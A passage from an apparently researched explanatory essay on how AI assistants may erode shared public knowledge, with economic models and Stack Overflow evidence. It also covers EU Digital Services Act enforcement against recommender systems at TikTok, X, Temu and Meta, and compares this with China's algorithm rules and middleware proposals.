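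In some cases the model has two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and a society's starting point determines which one it reaches. More accurate AI increases the range of starting points that lead to the outcome with no general knowledge, and beyond a certain accuracy all of them do. That outcome fits the definition of lock-in, because nobody gains by being the only one to make more effort.

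### Objections to the economic model

Kallel and El Louadi think the model describes a real danger, but that popular summaries present its conditional result as an unconditional prediction. Their main objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. It probably varies widely. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and can be liable for mistakes, so they may keep studying however good the software becomes. Someone fixing a spreadsheet has much less reason to learn anything beyond the answer.

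They also object that AI in the model uses general knowledge but doesn't produce it. AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are an obvious counterexample. AI could also make human effort more productive, for instance by helping a doctor turn an unusual case into a published report.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly answer this in an extension where AI generates new knowledge on its own. Their main results still hold unless this knowledge is a perfect substitute for human effort, but the collapsed state now retains some general knowledge. They concede a lot here, because if AI produced enough knowledge, the "collapsed" state could contain more than people have today.

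Two of the other objections are harder to judge. The model's fixed categories leave out new skills that AI may create, such as judging a machine's output, but nobody knows whether these would make up for the skills people lose. Kallel and El Louadi also point to a long record of false alarms, such as Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. They admit that this history proves little about AI, because writing stored the results of reasoning, while AI can do some of the reasoning.

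The final objection is to the remedy. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, the remedy proposed in the analysis is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI until public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company has a reason to make its product worse, and that countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on a limit. They prefer improving how people's findings are collected and shared. In the original model, this always makes people better off, whereas a cap on accuracy means giving up good advice.

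### The decline of Stack Overflow

The clearest sign so far that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that contributions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. These comparisons make it less likely that programmers were just losing interest in such sites. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite similar evidence from Wikipedia, where people have read and written less on topics that ChatGPT covers well.

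New knowledge may have fallen by less than the number of questions, which dropped by a quarter. Many questions repeat earlier ones, and those may have been the first that people took to chatbots. The reasoning may also have moved to private conversations and company websites, where researchers can't count it. Other programmers then lose a public answer, but the chatbot's owner may still have the information if it trains on the conversations.

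People may also spend the time they save on harder problems. In workplace studies that Kallel and El Louadi review, AI helped customer-service staff resolve problems faster and professionals write better documents in less time. Those studies did not measure whether anyone used the extra time to produce something others could learn from. None of this evidence tests the model's most distinctive prediction, that AI recommendations will get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing.

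### Who keeps finding things out?

Le connects falling contributions with outdated models through Rogers' paradox, an older idea from research on cultural evolution. Copying other people takes less effort than learning something firsthand, so copying spreads. But as more people copy, more of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when it is no better than learning firsthand, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

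In Le's version, people can either ask a model or find out for themselves. A correct answer gives a gain of 1, but finding out for themselves reduces that gain by 0.3, to 0.7. If the model is right more than 70 percent of the time, asking gives a higher average gain, so more people ask. They then repeat the model's answers in what they write, so the next model has less original text to learn from and is less accurate. Accuracy settles at 70 percent, where both choices give the same average gain.

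Some people must still be finding things out at that point. If the model copies text perfectly, their share is:

share = u × (1 − c) / [c × (1 − u) × (1 − s)]

Here *u* is the share of facts that change between model releases, *c* is the cost of finding things out, and *s* is the share of training text that models write directly. If 5 percent of facts change, the cost is 0.3 and models write none of the training text, about 12 percent of people must keep finding things out. If models write 30 percent of the text, the share of people rises to about 18 percent.

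The conclusion that nobody benefits from the model depends on everyone having the same cost of finding things out. When Le let costs vary between 0 and 0.6, with the same average, the model's accuracy settled at 81 percent and people gained 0.84 on average, compared with 0.70 without a model. People with the highest costs benefited most, and those who found things out for themselves were no worse off than before.

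Checking helps even when costs are equal. If people can check the model's answer at a cost of 0.05 and find out for themselves only when it is wrong, their average gain rises to 0.93. What they write also stays correct, so the next model learns from better text. In these equations, checking spreads whenever it costs less than 0.21. Le did not test this on real users, who may be less diligent than those in his model. Google's users, for example, rarely open the sources cited in its AI summaries, although it takes only a click.

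## The EU Digital Services Act: supervising recommender systems by law

People can check a chatbot's sources and companies can trace their data, but often nobody requires them to. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act makes several kinds of oversight compulsory for the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Wikipedia. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules with help from national regulators. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where those regulators meet, drew on risk reports from 25 services for its second annual review.

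### What companies have to do

| Article | What the company must do | What this offers overseers or users |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main criteria its recommender uses | Some idea of why a post appears |
| 34 | Assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year | A warning of possible harm |
| 35 | Take effective measures against those risks | Grounds for demanding a redesign |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | An outside opinion on compliance |
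| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling | A way to switch personalisation off |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Evidence for checking the company's claims |

Article 27 probably helps least. Users who learned that replies count more than likes would understand the feed a little better but still could not predict what it would show them.

A systemic risk is a society-wide harm that could come from a service's design, operation or use. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* lists the areas that companies must consider, including illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public health and the safety of minors. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires companies to assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Companies are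 therefore legally required to anticipate harms, which is the hardest part of governing a recommender.

The audit rules are meant to keep the auditor independent even though the company pays. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the fee cannot depend on the result, and an auditor has to stop after ten consecutive years. It could still be lenient in the hope of keeping the client for that long. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and explain which elements it could not examine. If the opinion is anything but positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt a plan or justify its refusal.

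Companies then publish their risk and audit reports. They can remove confidential information from the public versions, but regulators get the complete reports. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms.

Companies also pay for their own supervision, through an annual fee of at most 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. A company with a net income of €10 billion would pay no more than €5 million, which might cover a few dozen engineers and lawyers. Fines can be far larger, up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. With sales at that level, the maximum fine would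 be about $11 billion.

### The charges against TikTok

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, by the law firm Schjødt. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) reports that TikTok had 170 million users in the EU by early 2026. That year, the Commission published three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, which are formal accusations that the company can answer before the Commission makes any decision.

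In its February findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission alleged that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use. It said that TikTok had ignored warning signs in its own assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also said that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, adapt the recommender and add effective breaks, including at night. Stokel-Walker reported that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

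In July, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect minors. MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions cyberbullying and predatory behaviour among the risks. Part of the complaint was about the privacy of minors' accounts.

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November concern how TikTok's For You feed ranks videos. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It alleges that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it.

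### Why pressing "not interested" may change little

Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* gives more detail on two of the alleged failings. One is that the feed gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want.

Suppose, for example, that a feed scores each video by how many seconds it expects a user to watch, and subtracts 10 points if she has pressed "not interested" on similar ones. One user has pressed it on dieting videos, which upset her, but she still watches them for 40 seconds on average, and cooking videos for 25. A dieting video then scores 30 and ranks above a cooking video, which scores 25. The system also treats each dieting video she watches as more evidence that she wants another. If the feed ignored viewing time, the dieting video would score −10 and the cooking video 0.

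The other alleged failing is that TikTok's measures to vary the feed don't make similar videos much less frequent. For example, a rule against showing two similar videos in a row would allow up to 50 dieting videos in every 100, while a cap of one in ten would allow up to 10.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change, because the recommender would have much less information about people who never press a button. Likes might not make up for the lost information. According to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*, which relays reporting by Politico, a Commission official also treated likes as an indirect signal, less important than an explicit request to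 see less of something.

TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how its platform works, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. It also said it gives users direct control over what they see. On 3 December, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reported that the case was still open and did not list TikTok among the companies fined. TikTok could still avoid a fine by offering changes that the Commission accepts, as it did over advertising transparency in December 2025.

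The Commission has to show that TikTok's risk assessment or its countermeasures fell short of Articles 34 and 35, but not that the feed made anyone ill. This makes the case easier to win, but a win would not show how much harm the feed causes. Unhappy people may look for videos about sadness whatever the recommender does, so measuring the harm would take a randomised trial like those run on X.

### Companies that grade their own risks

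In its published risk report for 2025, TikTok acknowledged the basic problem with its recommendations but gave outsiders nothing to check. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the company wrote that recommendations based on past behaviour can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm their wellbeing even if every video follows the rules.

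But TikTok put this risk in a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and contact with other users, and rated the category as a whole "Medium-High" before its countermeasures and "Medium" after them. Isola points out that the report contains little about what users see after a first video on a sensitive subject, so readers can't reconstruct how TikTok arrived at the rating for rabbit holes.

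To justify the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but its main measure against rabbit holes spaces out videos that do not break the rules. TikTok could therefore remove every forbidden video and still show someone fifty permitted ones about the same distressing subject. A more useful figure would be how often users see several such videos within an hour, with and without the measure.

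Meta gave a similar figure in response to a complaint about scam advertisements. In December 2026, the Commission alleged that Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that the risk had stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta rejected the findings and said that it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. This figure counts only scams that Meta found or users reported, so it doesn't show how many others people may have seen.

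Regulators can avoid relying on platforms' self-assessments by collecting their own evidence, as the European Commission did with the shopping site Temu. It had an independent organisation buy and test products from Temu, and a very high share of the chargers failed basic safety standards. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping rather than information about its own site, according to NewsGhana's *EU Fines Temu €200m Over Dangerous Baby Products*. In May 2026, the Commission fined Temu €200 million for that assessment, which had also neglected the risks of the site's recommender system (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

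Regulators could test a feed in a similar way by creating accounts that linger on certain videos and recording what the feed shows next. These tests would show how the recommender responds to a given signal, but regulators would need TikTok's records to find out how many real people behave like the test accounts.

The Board's annual review does little to correct the companies' ratings. Under the Act, the review should include best practices for reducing risks, but the second edition, like the first, describes what companies reported without identifying any of it as good practice. It also expressly makes no judgment about whether anyone complied. This caution may protect the Commission's open cases, but smaller platforms looking for effective measures will find no recommendations in the review.

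### How long a case takes

The Commission has imposed three fines under the Act: €120 million on X in December 2025, €200 million on Temu in May 2026 and €550 million on the shopping site AliExpress in July 2026. The AliExpress fine is the largest so far, according to Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*. By early December 2026, the Commission had also made preliminary findings in 20 cases. The table shows how long several outcomes took.

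| Matter | Case opened | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising and researchers' access | December 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| Temu: risk assessment | October 2024 | Fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| TikTok: advertising transparency | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 22 months |
| Meta: reporting illegal content and appeals | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 months |
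| TikTok: For You feed | February 2024 | No decision by 3 December 2026 | Over 33 months so far |

A team that changed a feed's ranking weekly would have made about 145 changes since the TikTok case opened. Companies can change rankings much faster in an emergency, as Meta did around the 2020 election. Temu complained that its fine concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems.

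The Commission tells critics that its decisions have to stand up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. The law also requires companies to assess and reduce risks whichever ranking they use, so changing the algorithm does not free them from this duty. But if the Commission proves that a feed was harmful in 2024, it still has to find out whether the current feed is harmful.

Change takes time even after a fine. Temu had until the end of August to submit a plan, which the Commission accepted in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Under the plan, Temu will examine whether its recommender spreads illegal products, and it had four months from the plan's acceptance to produce an interim assessment. The Commission will therefore receive Temu's assessment of its own recommender more than two years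 after opening the case.

A slow case can also be profitable for the company. Temu's parent had revenues of $54 billion in 2024, so the fine was about 0.4 percent of a year's revenue. If a risky design raised revenue by 1 percent, two years of it would bring in more than four times the fine. The Commission can impose periodic penalties on a company that still doesn't comply, and these may matter more than the first fine.

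Commitments can bring practical improvements without a fine. Meta agreed to let users reach its form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 needed before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Users will also be able to give reasons when they appeal a decision to remove or demote a post. Regulators can verify changes like these by using the site, but they would have more trouble checking that a company had stopped using viewing time in a ranking model.

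### The X decision and the regulator's own secrecy

The first fine dealt mostly with what people could see and check on X. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes three grounds: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. X once gave checkmarks to people whose identity it had confirmed, but later sold checkmarks to subscribers. The Commission calculated that reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each researcher's application for data access. It also noted that X showed subscribers' replies more prominently, but did not fine X for how its feed ranks posts.

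Outsiders learned these details because a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026. The Commission had issued only a press release. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026), Alaphilippe, the head of a European group that studies disinformation, describes asking for the full text and being refused. One of the Commission's reasons was that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. That could be true, since companies hand over internal documents during an investigation. But citizens who want to check whether the Commission treats platforms fairly must then depend on the Commission for information, much as the Commission depends on the platforms.

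### How many people switch personalisation off

According to an unnamed official cited by Mediafax, 0.2 percent of TikTok users choose the non-personalised feed. If that rate applies to all 170 million users in the EU, about 340,000 people choose it. In the 2023 experiment on X, 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the participants were active American users who had agreed to join a study, and because the platforms offer different choices. X puts its feeds side by side at the top of the screen, while TikTok's option is in the settings. Someone who leaves X's ranked feed still sees posts from the accounts she follows, whereas TikTok's alternative mostly offers videos that are popular with other people, which may interest her much less.

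A feed of popular videos meets Article 38 because it doesn't use a profile of the viewer. It should keep a user out of a personal rabbit hole, but like the Music Lab charts, it shows people what is already popular. If half of TikTok's users switched to it, their viewing would probably become more concentrated on a few hits.

The option to turn off personalisation protects very few people in practice, since only 0.2 percent of users choose it. The other 99.8 percent do not necessarily want personalisation, as some will never have heard of the option. Turning it off may also come too late for some users, because people who left X's ranked feed kept much the same attitudes and follows. The Commission's demand that TikTok change its default feed would reach far more users.

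### Whether researchers get the data

The Act gives researchers two ways to get data. Platforms must give qualified researchers studying systemic risks access, without undue delay, to data that is already public on their sites. To get internal data, researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for many of the largest companies. These applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation, independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure, and they must publish their results free of charge.

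Once the regulator approves a data request, the platform has 15 days to object. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide. Liesenfeld explains in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* that lawmakers hoped access to data would produce independent evidence about threats to society.

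The approved route could supply evidence that earlier studies lacked, such as the dates and effects of ranking changes. But it opened only in late October 2025, and enforcement so far has mainly concerned public data. X's restrictions on such data contributed to its fine, and the Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok on the same subject in October 2025, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. Temu faces a separate inquiry over researchers' access. Companies that are reluctant to share public data are unlikely to share internal records more readily.

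With full access to a platform's records, researchers could look for users who drifted towards videos about sadness, but they could not tell from the records alone whether the feed caused the drift. The Act entitles them to data but does not let them run their own experiments on a platform, so the best evidence may come from trials that the companies have already conducted.

### Vague risks and lawful speech

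*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the list of systemic risks "broad and ambiguous". A company told to protect "civic discourse" could reasonably promote news, show less political content or do nothing. X argued that the Act needed more guidelines before the Commission could enforce it, and the Commission replied that it was enforceable as written.

One argument for leaving the categories open is that if lawmakers had listed the dangerous features of 2022, platforms could have built different ones. The Commission can also avoid the vaguest areas by choosing cases with good evidence. One official told Politico that the rabbit-hole investigation focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. This approach probably leaves some real harms unaddressed, since a gradual fall in the variety of what a whole population reads is much harder to document.

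Vagueness matters more when the subject is lawful speech. Chan (2025), in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, reported for the Associated Press that the fine against X risked renewing tensions with Washington over free speech. Alaphilippe calls the claim that the EU is censoring people "fanciful and nonsensical". The fines so far support him, because they were for misleading labels, missing information and poor controls on illegal goods.

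The TikTok case is less clear-cut. Turning off viewing time as a ranking signal would affect videos about cookery and politics as much as those about sadness, so the remedy does not favour any opinion. But to decide whether a feed contains too many videos about isolation, somebody has to define the subject and set a limit. A video by someone recovering from an eating disorder might count as harmful repetition or as help. Under the Act, companies must consider freedom of expression when they choose measures. They can cite this duty if regulators ask for too much, but it does not settle such cases.

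Regulators could have more influence during a crisis. If there is a serious threat to public security or health, Article 36 lets the Commission, on the Board's recommendation, require platforms to assess whether they are contributing to it and to take action if they are. The measures can last up to three months, extendable by up to three more. The platform chooses the measures, but the Commission can make it reconsider them. This power would be more useful to a government with bad intentions than an annual risk report.

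### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's rules of March 2022 came into force before the Digital Services Act. They have some of the same protections, along with much more control over content. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations and to choose or delete the labels used to target them. Companies must not design algorithms that addict people.

Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register those algorithms with the state within ten working days of launching the service. This gives officials information much sooner than a European case would, but a written description has the same weakness as the Article 27 disclosures.

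The Chinese rules also tell companies to promote mainstream values, which gives officials explicit authority over which opinions recommenders should favour. They have no provision for independent researchers like the one in Article 40. A law can therefore require an off switch and ban addictive design while also letting the state control speech. For Europeans who worry about such control, the main questions are who can challenge the regulator in court and who can see its evidence.

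### Letting users choose who ranks for them

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and his co-authors at Stanford proposed in 2020 that users choose who ranks the posts they see, so that neither the platform nor the government controls ranking. Independent companies would offer "middleware", software that sits between a platform and its users and orders or filters the posts. Each user could choose a ranking by, for example, a newspaper, a religious group or a consumer organisation. The platform would still host the posts but would have less power over which ones people see.

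The social network Bluesky has let users do something similar since 2023. Anyone with the technical skill can build a custom feed, such as one that shows only photographs of birds. When a user opens it, the builder's server sends Bluesky an ordered list of posts, and the app displays them. A user who dislikes the order can switch to another feed without losing touch with her friends, which removes one of the main causes of lock-in on social networks.

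This would answer part of the objection about speech, since no single body would decide how much politics or sadness is too much. It would also spread supervision across many rankers. A hundred independent rankers with a million users each would all be far below the 45 million users at which the Act's strictest duties begin. They might not have to assess their risks or pay for audits, even though together they would decide what 100 million people see. Some might also want users' private data to personalise their rankings, which would recreate Facebook's problem of tracing data once many recipients have it.

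The experience of TikTok and X suggests that most people would stay with the ranking they were given first. But the Bing experiment suggested that people can decline an option because they have never tried it. A platform or regulator could test middleware in the same way, by giving new users a different ranker for two weeks and then asking which one they want.
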